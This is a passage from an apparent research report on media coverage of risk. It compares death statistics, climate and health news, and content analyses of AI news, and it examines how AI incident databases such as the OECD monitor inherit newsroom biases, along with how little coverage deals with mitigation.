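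The terrorism figure is less meaningful than it looks, because the researchers counted articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts but only the 16 deaths in the United States, and 2023 was the year Hamas attacked Israel. Their search terms for homicide included "shooting", "execution" and "killing", which also occur in war reporting. The finding about heart disease and cancer is more reliable, because even with stricter search terms for violence, those two causes would still account for most of the deaths and a small part of the coverage.

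A death count also measures past harm rather than risk. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 and nearly 3,000 in 2001, so an editor who set coverage by the previous year's deaths would have given terrorism far too little coverage in 2001. Low counts may partly reflect successful prevention.

### Editors or readers?

Sources cannot explain much of the skew in coverage of deaths, since any reporter can look up the statistics. Editors choose what to cover, but they may be serving their readers. Ritchie and her colleagues argue that rare deaths come with a name, a face and a new headline, that readers click on these stories, and that news organisations need the clicks. A commentary in Nieman Lab (2019) also pointed to the pace of publishing, because there is little new to report about kidney disease when an audience expects updates by the minute.

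*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (World Economic Forum, 2019) describes an earlier comparison, by a team led by Owen Shen, of American deaths with Google searches and with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Cancer made up 37 per cent of the searches but only 13 to 14 per cent of the coverage, which suggests that editors were ignoring real demand. Heart disease made up only 2 to 3 per cent of both, so readers and editors neglected it equally. But searches may be a poor measure of what people want from the news, because people search for a disease when they or their relatives have it and may still prefer to read about a murder.

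Some writers think news selection needs no correction. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) argues that the news is bound to distort reality because nothing unusual is happening in most places. Ritchie and her colleagues partly agree. They don't think coverage should match deaths exactly, and they expect that a newspaper that constantly covered kidney failure would go out of business. But they worry that readers mistake the mix of stories for the state of the world. In 23 of the 27 surveys Gallup has run since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the previous year, although crime fell a great deal over the period.

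Isch's study has the most useful result on remedies. It found that frightening coverage often mentions them. He coded 1,540 articles for the kinds of prevention they mentioned. Articles on sensational risks such as homicide often discussed policy, while those on chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do, such as exercise. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, describes the same study and includes technology as a third category of remedy. Heavy coverage of a danger may therefore bring political remedies into the news. But Isch counted mentions, so a single sentence about a gun bill in a report on a shooting would have counted, and few such articles would qualify as mitigation stories.

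### Which climate papers reach the news

Climate research is a closer parallel to AI safety, because journalists covering it choose among studies. In *The climate change research that makes the front page*, Perga, Sarrasin and colleagues (2023) took the 51,230 scientific articles on climate change published in 2020 and compared the 100 that received the most news coverage with a random subset. The most covered papers came mainly from natural science and health, and dealt with large-scale changes that scientists had already observed or projected for the end of the century. Research on society, the economy, technology and energy was largely missing, as was research on local and short-term processes and solutions.

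In a later article for the magazine *Eos*, *From newsworthiness to news usefulness in climate change research*, Perga and three co-authors reported that the ten most covered papers included ones on megadrought, on hurricanes that last longer in a warmer world, and on the survival of polar bears. An assessment of aviation in a carbon-neutral world was typical of work that rarely made the news. They also cited evidence that British and American media under-reported the mitigation volume of the Fifth Assessment Report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

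Much of this skew begins before any journalist is involved. More than 40 per cent of the coverage in 2020 was about studies in six prominent journals, and a journal's prestige sometimes predicted coverage better than an article's contents did. These journals favour the natural sciences and global questions. They also have strong press offices, and universities put more effort into publicising their papers. Perga told the University of Lausanne that the most renowned publications favour end-of-century studies, which journalists then cover widely. Reporters who choose studies from the best-known journals can therefore cover few solutions even if they don't prefer bad news.

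Like other baselines based on the volume of work, the random subset does not account for how much each paper matters to the public. A typical paper on local adaptation may matter less than a leading paper on drought, so some of the difference may reflect good judgement by journalists. Perga and her colleagues also argue that the resulting coverage fails to move people to act, but they based this on a review of psychological research and did not measure readers' behaviour.

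### Danger and remedy in the same report

*Threat Without Efficacy?* (2014), by Hart and Feldman, examined how often climate reports on the American television networks ABC, CBS and NBC covered both the danger and the remedy. According to the University of Michigan's *Network news climate change stories rarely report both impact, action*, they coded 440 transcripts from a six-year period ending in 2011. Of these, 60 per cent mentioned the effects of climate change and 59 per cent discussed action against it, but the networks rarely combined the two.

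The nearly equal totals are evidence against a simple shortage of remedies. The two shares add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of the broadcasts must have included both topics, compared with about 35 per cent if the networks had mixed them at random. A viewer could therefore hear about danger one evening and about policy on another. Under the Extended Parallel Process Model, the policy news may come too late for someone who has already stopped watching.

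Hart and Feldman found that broadcasts presented the effects of climate change mainly as environmental harm but presented action on it mainly as political conflict. The broadcasts also often mixed encouraging and discouraging information about whether action would work. This fits news-values theory, which predicts that a remedy needs some other news value, here conflict, to make up for its lack of drama.

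In *Polarizing news?*, Feldman (2017), Hart and another colleague extended the analysis to four newspapers. All four were more likely to discuss effects and action in separate articles than together, so the separation was not limited to short television reports. The *Wall Street Journal* was the least likely to discuss the threat and the most likely to include discouraging information about remedies, while encouraging information was about equally common in all four. An editor's or a newspaper's outlook can evidently change how a remedy looks even when the number of remedies is the same.

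Neither study can show whether the separation starts with sources or editors. A scientific paper on melting ice and a vote in Congress reach newsrooms on different days and from different people, and reporters may simply keep them separate.

### Exaggeration before the newsroom

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined whether exaggeration entered through press releases or news stories. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They checked whether each press release or story went further than the article in its advice to readers, claims of cause and effect, or conclusions about humans from animal research.

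| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the difference between accurate and inaccurate stories therefore matches a difference between press releases, which the universities' own staff wrote, often with the scientists' help. When the release was accurate, journalists added exaggeration in 10 to 18 per cent of cases. The study is observational, so press officers and reporters may tend to exaggerate the same findings independently. A follow-up by Bratton and colleagues (2019) found the association again in press releases from 2014 and 2015.

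Sumner and colleagues also tested whether exaggeration affects selection, and found little evidence that exaggerated press releases led to more news coverage than accurate ones. If that holds elsewhere, press officers gain little coverage by overstating, and a careful account of a safeguard would not lose coverage for being careful. It might still lose coverage because of its subject, a possibility the study did not test.

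### Negative words and clicks

The best evidence about audiences comes from randomised trials that the American news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different visitors at random, and kept the most successful. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headline variations, which had received about 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views.

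Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it. Because readers were randomly shown different headlines for the same story, the wording must have caused the difference. The effect of one word is small, adding three or four clicks to an average of about 154 per 10,000 views. But an editor who repeatedly runs such tests and keeps the headlines with the most clicks will drift towards negative ones without deciding to.

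When Robertson and her colleagues separated the emotions in Upworthy's headline trials, they found that sad words raised the click rate, words expressing fear or joy lowered it, and angry words made no clear difference. A frightening headline about an AI catastrophe might therefore attract fewer readers than a sad one about someone hurt by a chatbot. But Upworthy specialised in uplifting stories, and its readers may not resemble newspaper readers. The trials also compared headlines for the same story, so they cannot show whether readers would choose a story about a danger over one about its remedy.

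### What carries over to AI

The mechanisms in these studies probably affect AI news too. Reporters rely on company announcements for stories about new models, as they rely on university press releases for health stories, and AI stories compete for the same clicks. When a company publishes a long technical report alongside a short announcement, researchers could use Sumner and colleagues' method to check whether a newspaper's overstatement was already in the announcement or first appeared in the article.

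These ratios cannot be calculated for AI because there is no agreed count of the deaths it causes. American officials assign each death one underlying cause from a standard list. No such list exists for harm from AI, and people would disagree about whether to blame the software, its user or its maker for, say, a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan. The method fails entirely for existential risk. Human extinction has never happened, and a ratio with zero deaths as its denominator is undefined, so it cannot be used to measure the danger. Lichtenstein and colleagues had to leave smallpox out of their ratios for the same reason, as nobody in the United States had died of it since 1949.

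Official counts can miss more cases than news reports do. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, estimated that 1,166 people died in encounters with the police in 2015. Death certificates correctly identified about 45 per cent of these deaths, while a database that *Guardian* journalists compiled, largely from news reports, included about 93 per cent. If a regulator began to publish AI incidents, differences between its list and newspaper coverage could likewise come from errors in the list.

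AI also has no settled body of mitigation research to compare with the news. Perga and her colleagues could search for climate papers in journals, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its review of mitigation as a separate volume. Much work on AI safety appears in company reports or on websites, or is never published. Researchers also disagree about which work counts as safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful. The narrower the definition, the larger mitigation's share of news coverage would look compared with its share of research.

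AI news differs most from science, health and climate news in its sources. An AI company that announces a danger is often describing its own product, and may be offering the remedy as well, whereas a university that exaggerates a finding about wine and heart disease does not sell wine. Genetics in the 1970s is a closer parallel. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from different organisms, publicly raised the possibility that newly created organisms might escape and cause contamination. In an account by Rosenberg (1978), quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the public first praised the scientists for their responsibility. Speculation then grew, the scariest scenarios got the widest publicity, and people ended up vilifying the scientists. The researchers soon regretted having raised the matter.

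An AI company may benefit from warning that its model is dangerously capable, because the warning also advertises the capability. The same company could lose customers by admitting a flaw, so it has reasons to overstate some dangers and keep quiet about others. A list of AI companies' announcements is therefore a worse baseline for measuring news selection than death certificates are, since the companies decide which dangers and safeguards to announce.

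## What content analyses of AI news have found

Most researchers who study AI news count what newsrooms published, without an outside record to compare it with. Some describe the coverage as cheerful and led by industry, while others find that it dwells on harm. These findings seem to contradict one another largely because the researchers counted different things.

### Industry news before ChatGPT

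In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), an early study that later researchers often cite, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nielsen later gave the main figures in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33 per cent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

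The 60 per cent figure counts what prompted each story, so it measures news selection more directly than most later counts do. It fits the prediction that journalists favour events with a date and a spokesperson, such as product launches. A reporter can use a launch as the occasion for a critical article, so the figure does not measure tone. But Brennen and Nielsen found that the coverage often amplified companies' claims about AI's value and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter, which left little room for public action.

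Other early studies had similar findings. Nielsen cites a Canadian team that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues that found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that business was a dominant topic in five major newspapers' AI coverage between 2009 and 2018. The tone may have been changing by then. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to 2016 that found largely optimistic reporting, followed by more critical articles in the later years.

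Nielsen also reports that many computer scientists privately made the opposite complaint to him, that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which journalists highlight claims about extinction while neglecting present problems such as discrimination. Nielsen accepted that such articles exist but judged that they did not dominate coverage.

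In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The sample included 100 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, 60 from the *New York Times* and 48 from the *Washington Post*, all of which mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

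Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent, but the three newspapers differed a great deal. Benefits led by 58 to 27 per cent in the *Journal*, while costs led by 43 to 38 per cent in the *Times* and by 50 to 29 per cent in the *Post*. The overall figures are weighted toward the *Journal*, which supplied nearly half the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits and costs would be almost level, at 42 and 40 per cent.

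Tone also varied with the people quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles where every cited source had a stake in the AI product, compared with 12 per cent where none did. Vicsek and her colleagues counted university researchers who described their own systems as having a stake, so that group was not limited to companies. The sources may not have caused the difference, because reporters choose them to suit the story, calling the maker about a product launch but other people about a wrongful arrest. Some journalists supplied the criticism themselves. In the *Times*, 38 per cent of articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7 per cent in the *Journal*.

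Few of these articles were alarming. The most common criticism, in 53 per cent of them, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Grand promises were also rare, and Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment than hype. Readers of these newspapers in early 2022 would mostly have seen AI described as an everyday technology with practical uses and irritating faults.

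### Negative impacts in six countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI risks the press reports. They searched GDELT, a database of online news worldwide, for English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their 40 search terms returned 921,057 links, of which 178,172 were to sites on a list of recognised news outlets. They could download only 31,252 of these, because the rest were missing or behind a paywall or registration page.

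They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out articles that described some effect of AI on people or society. Of the 20,935 articles it selected, 12,385 contained at least one negative effect. The model summarized each of the 36,793 negative effects in one sentence and assigned it to one of the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 56 earlier lists of AI risks. When the researchers checked 300 of these assignments against their own, the model scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 would mean no errors.

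The table shows the percentage of articles in each country's sample that mentioned each category. One article can mention several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
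| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 | 12,385 |

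The largest category includes lost jobs, inequality, damage to creative work, energy use and a race between AI developers. It also includes inadequate regulation, so an article about the lack of an AI law would count as coverage of a risk. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, likewise found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* discussed societal and economic effects more than any others. Existential risk has no row of its own and falls mostly under AI system safety, together with ordinary unreliability, so the 19 per cent in that row does not show how often the press wrote about extinction.

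The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Their cause is less clear, because each of the smaller samples came largely from one newsroom. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 72 per cent of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71 per cent of the Israeli ones. The apparent national difference in concern about jobs and inequality may therefore reflect the editorial choices of these two newspapers.

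Allaham and colleagues sorted US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 per cent of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of right-wing articles and 25 per cent of left-wing ones. As examples of these risks, right-wing outlets wrote about governments making AI "woke" and chatbots favouring liberal newspapers, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. In articles about AI system safety, left-wing outlets stressed weak safeguards and unreliable answers, and right-wing outlets wrote more about AI escaping control or destroying humanity.

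The researchers also compared the news with the Repository's source documents. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the documents, 71 per cent of which mentioned it. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in the documents but fifth in the news, almost level with AI system safety. They concluded that journalists give more weight than researchers do to harms that people can see in daily life. Only the rankings can be compared, because a catalogue of risks may list dozens while a news article usually covers one or two. The documents also show only which risks experts discuss, and experts may often discuss a risk that they don't consider large.

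### North American caution and the region's other news

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared AI articles with other articles from the same newspapers to test whether newspapers that are gloomy about AI are gloomy about other topics too. They searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published between 1 January 2022 and 9 September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They kept the 8,924 of 48,201 results in which GPT-4o listed AI among the three central topics, and drew a comparison group of 1,000 articles per region from the rejected results.

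The researchers asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to give the moral of each story in a sentence, reduce the story to a few keywords, and judge its tone. They then sorted common keywords into two groups, caution (such as *risk*, *privacy* and *responsibility*) and innovation (such as *growth*, *progress* and *opportunity*).

| Probability of a negative tone | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
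|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American newspapers were more than twice as likely as the other newspapers studied to write negatively about AI, but they were less negative about AI than about other subjects. Their AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. When the researchers compared articles of the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points, so differences in tone accounted for about two thirds of it. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper. Within North American AI news, articles about politics were the most negative, while those about healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance tended to be positive.

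Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) had also found relatively negative AI coverage in North America in an earlier study of 12 countries. But the comparison articles suggest that AI gets milder treatment there than most news does, so these figures give little support to the claim that American editors single out AI for alarm.

The adjustment may remove too much, though. An article can have a negative tone because it reports a danger from AI, so holding tone constant can hide some of the caution the researchers wanted to measure. The 15.1-point gap overstates what is special about AI, and the 5.0-point gap may understate it. The comparison group is also limited to articles that matched a search for "AI", so it is not a sample of the region's news in general. In their published prompt for judging tone, the researchers ask how a story represents AI, which is an odd question about an article that barely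 mentions it.

The list of cautionary keywords also makes it hard to study coverage of remedies, because it includes *safety*, *accountability*, *fairness* and *transparency*. An article concluding that a new safety law protects patients could count as cautionary, as could one about a chatbot harming a patient.

Coverage in the other regions is not a neutral standard either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found steady optimism, national pride and almost no mention of risk. In Piper and Pearman's sample, 700 of the 1,686 Chinese articles about AI came from the state-owned *China Daily*. The low share of negative articles may partly reflect what editors there are allowed to print.

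### Coverage from 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT led to a surge of articles about AI, and coverage in some newspapers became more dramatic. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit found what they call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society though nobody knows how, but they did not find systematic hype.

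A hopeful article and a frightened one can both treat AI as unstoppable, so a count of positive and negative articles would miss this idea. It matters for efficacy information because readers who believe that AI's spread is unavoidable have less reason to look for ways to control it. Magalhães argued that presenting AI this way had served the interests of large technology companies, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

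*Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thesis on established American media, found that frightening stories centred on disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms, environmental harm and existential risk. Existential risk had been marginal two years earlier in Vicsek and her colleagues' sample.

Two counts from 2025 nevertheless found more positive news than negative. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 1,189 articles and kept the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. They judged tone from the headline and subheading alone, and rated 47 per cent positive, 32 per cent neutral and 21 per cent negative. The largest category was strategy and positioning, with a third of the articles. Trade publications were more positive than national news media, and articles about regulation, employees or companies that hardly used AI were more critical than the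 rest.

Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma, a commercial media-monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles from 500 outlets and rated 57 per cent of them positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive.

### Why the counts disagree

Content analyses can classify the same article differently without any of them being wrong. Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital has bought software that reads X-rays. The headline promises faster cancer checks, an executive from the company praises the product, and in the eighth paragraph a doctor warns that it misses more tumours in some groups of patients. Brennen and Nielsen would count the article as tied to industry. If the company were Danish, Vestergaard and her colleagues would call the article positive, because they read only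 the headline and subheading. Vicsek and her colleagues would say that benefits dominated, with some drawbacks. Allaham and his colleagues would count it as an article on negative effects, under discrimination. Piper and Pearman's software might identify fairness as the article's moral and classify it as cautionary.

| Count | Coverage studied | What the coders judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
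| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Occasion for the story | Nearly 60% tied to industry |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Balance of benefits and costs in the whole article | Benefits dominate in 46%, costs in 37% |
| Allaham and colleagues | English-language news sites in six countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | Any mention of a negative effect | About 40% of AI articles |
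| Piper and Pearman | 12 newspapers and broadcasters in four regions, January 2022 to September 2024 | Tone and moral of the whole article | 33% of North American AI articles negative |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish media on AI in Danish companies, 2025 | Tone of headline and subheading | 47% positive, 21% negative |
| Middle East AI News | 500 outlets, 2025 | Tone | 57% positive |

The same set of articles can give opposite impressions depending on whether researchers count mentions or judge tone. In Vicsek and her colleagues' sample, at least 64 per cent of the articles mentioned a cost of AI, and at least 67 per cent mentioned a benefit. A researcher could truthfully report that nearly two thirds of the articles discussed AI's drawbacks, or that articles led by benefits outnumbered those led by costs. The table's 40 per cent for Allaham and his colleagues is based on mentions.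 Of the 31,252 articles they downloaded, 12,385 mentioned a negative effect, including some that were mostly favourable.

The choice of search terms affects what a content analysis finds. The Danish team searched for words linked to companies, so they were bound to find many articles about business strategy. Allaham and his colleagues took nine of their 40 search terms from articles about AI failures, and their full list includes "facial recognition", "deepfake", "predictive policing" and "autonomous weapon". Their sample probably contains more bad news than a search for "artificial intelligence" alone would have found. It also leaves out most paywalled articles, and the *Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three newspapers in Vicsek and her colleagues' study, has a paywall.

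Several of these studies appeared in 2025 or 2026 but describe older news. The articles in Magalhães and Smit's study end in September 2023, Piper and Pearman's in September 2024 and Allaham and his colleagues' in October 2024. They miss the coverage of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and the lawsuits and investigations about chatbots and suicide that became prominent later. In all six countries, the press gave the least coverage to human-computer interaction, a category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots, but that may have changed. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, gathered 20,581 items from August 2024 to July 2025, but these were headlines, which rarely have room to mention a remedy.

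Together, these counts make it unlikely that newsrooms in general strongly prefer stories about AI's dangers to stories about its new capabilities. They are much less informative about coverage of mitigation, because an article's tone is a poor guide to whether it discusses mitigation. In Denmark, articles about regulation were among the more critical, and in North America the most negative AI articles were about politics, which includes lawmaking. A newspaper that doubled its reporting on AI laws could therefore appear more negative about AI.

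### How news reports become incident counts

Policymakers also get AI news through statistics on AI incidents, which look more official than news stories. The two best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mostly on news articles.

Volunteers submit articles, court filings and posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group reports of the same event under one number. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database in the spring of 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article after they happen to read it, so an event normally has to interest a reporter, an editor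 and then a volunteer to enter the database.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
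2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident is an event in which AI led to actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is one in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm.
3. The software classifies each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of the three articles about an incident describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
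4. A language model writes a summary from three articles in different outlets, chosen by how highly the outlets rank in their country.
5. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to merge them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. A later article is likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can be counted several times. On 4 December 2026 the monitor contained two entries, with slightly different titles, for one fall in Bitcoin's price that journalists linked to fears about AI and encryption.

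### Why the number of incidents rose

The OECD monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gave a similar 2025 average of approximately 330. The AI Incident Database grew from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to 2026 AI Index figures repeated by the security firm RockCyber. That is about 30 a month, a tenth of the OECD's number. The two trackers draw on much the same news, but their counts can differ tenfold because the AI Incident Database uses volunteers and the OECD uses software.

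Mengesha and colleagues explain why neither total measures how dangerous AI is. A count of incidents rises if people report a larger share of them, if more people use AI, or if each use becomes more harmful. Epidemiologists handle the same problem by separating the number of cases of a disease from the number of people exposed to it. The researchers propose doing this for AI, one narrow question at a time. If exposure grows while harm per use falls, they call the risk "mitigating", and if both grow, they call it "escalating". When the data are too poor to tell, they don't classify the risk.

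Their example is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database found two fully matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The estimated number of harms rose at least five thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite stories rather than single cases, and one of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Neither increase shows how much the chatbots' behaviour changed.

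The OECD notes on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. In a January 2026 talk, the OECD team reported that the number of incidents was rising while the rate relative to all AI events stayed stable. Most of the rise could therefore come from the growth of AI news. But the share of incidents in the news does not measure risk either. If companies announce twice as many products and reporters cover them all, that share falls even if AI harms just as many people as before.

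The OECD says that about 10 of the roughly 1,000 AI events its monitor covers each day are incidents or hazards (1 per cent), though the same page also gives an average of 30 a day (3 per cent). Either way, very little AI news meets the monitor's test for harm or plausible harm. The test would miss critical articles that don't describe a specific event, but the proportion is still hard to reconcile with the idea that danger dominates AI news.

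### What the databases inherit from newsrooms

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The biases multiply, as in the chain Galtung and Ruge described between an event and the printed page. If a dramatic failure had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each filter and a slow, obscure one had a 50 per cent chance, the dramatic failure would be about 17 times as likely to be recorded.

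A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media is likely to enter the AI incident databases, but a credit-scoring program that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is unlikely to, because no single victim can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist writes about it. The databases therefore skew towards the sudden, clear events with identifiable victims that newsrooms prefer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide covers "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

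Companies rarely report their own AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three public databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They had to screen the OECD monitor's entries one by one for actual harm, since the monitor groups news reports about hazards as well as incidents. In the 1,901 cases that they could match with company filings, the companies responsible had reported fewer than 2 per cent themselves.

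Incident dates are unreliable too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases usually record the date of a report, which can be months after the event. Its model of incident trends therefore estimates this delay and uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, and warns that not all of them happened in those months.

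These counts are still useful for studying the news itself. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rose, some fell, and some fluctuated. A theme's share may fall only because journalists moved on to another subject, even if the number of people harmed is growing.

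The monitor also lists some mitigation stories as hazards. On 4 and 5 December 2026, its list of hazards included a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up to help its industry prepare for AI attacks on encryption. It also included Google and Mozilla dropping an encryption standard after a warning from the US National Security Agency, and proposed Chinese rules against excessive emotional attachment to robots. The software classified each event as a hazard because the measure responded to a plausible future harm. By this report's definitions, the fund and the change of encryption standard are mitigation stories, but anyone who uses the monitor's total to measure AI danger will count them as two more threats.

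## How much AI news deals with mitigation

An article's tone reveals little about whether it covers a remedy, so researchers have to count coverage of mitigation separately, and hardly any have. The closest studies counted recommendations, examined whom journalists hold responsible, or measured how well articles explain the risks they mention.

### Recommendations and responsibility

The highest figure comes from an early study, *AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020), which searched a news database in October 2018 for English-language articles in which a term for AI appeared within two words of a term for ethics. Of the 254 articles kept, all but two raised an ethical problem, most often prejudice in software, and 208 (82 per cent) also contained a recommendation.

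That figure is high partly because of the search. Articles about the ethics of AI tend to end with advice, and the search left out reports on new products or crashes that never mentioned ethics. Many of the recommendations also lacked detail. The largest group, with 78 mentions, encouraged public involvement, and 27 of those only called for public debate. One newspaper article from 2014 asked whether a driverless car should swerve into pedestrians to avoid a lorry. It proposed that people settle the matter soon, preferably in a public discussion, but described no existing remedy.

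Lee and Park examined whom the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* hold responsible for creating and for solving the ethical problems of generative AI. The two newspapers mentioned societal responsibility more often than individual responsibility. In framing research, societal responsibility usually means that of governments, companies and other institutions, while individual responsibility means that of particular people, such as a student who cheats. The overall result combines responsibility for causing problems with responsibility for solving them, so an article accusing a company of copying books and one calling on Congress to pass a copyright law would both add to the societal total.

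If newspapers treat AI's problems as matters for institutions, readers may find advice on personal conduct irrelevant. They will mainly need to know whether officials and companies act when the public asks them to, which is a question of external efficacy. Counting whom articles hold responsible cannot show whether the articles provide that information.

*Media Framing of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Basch, Hillyer and colleagues, 2026) came closest to weighing problems against solutions. It examined whether journalists put more emphasis on defining the problem and judging it morally than on new ways of teaching and changes in schools. Basch and colleagues screened 2,369 items published in mainstream American media between January 2023 and September 2025, kept the 542 that dealt substantially with education, and coded 3,469 mentions, about six per article.

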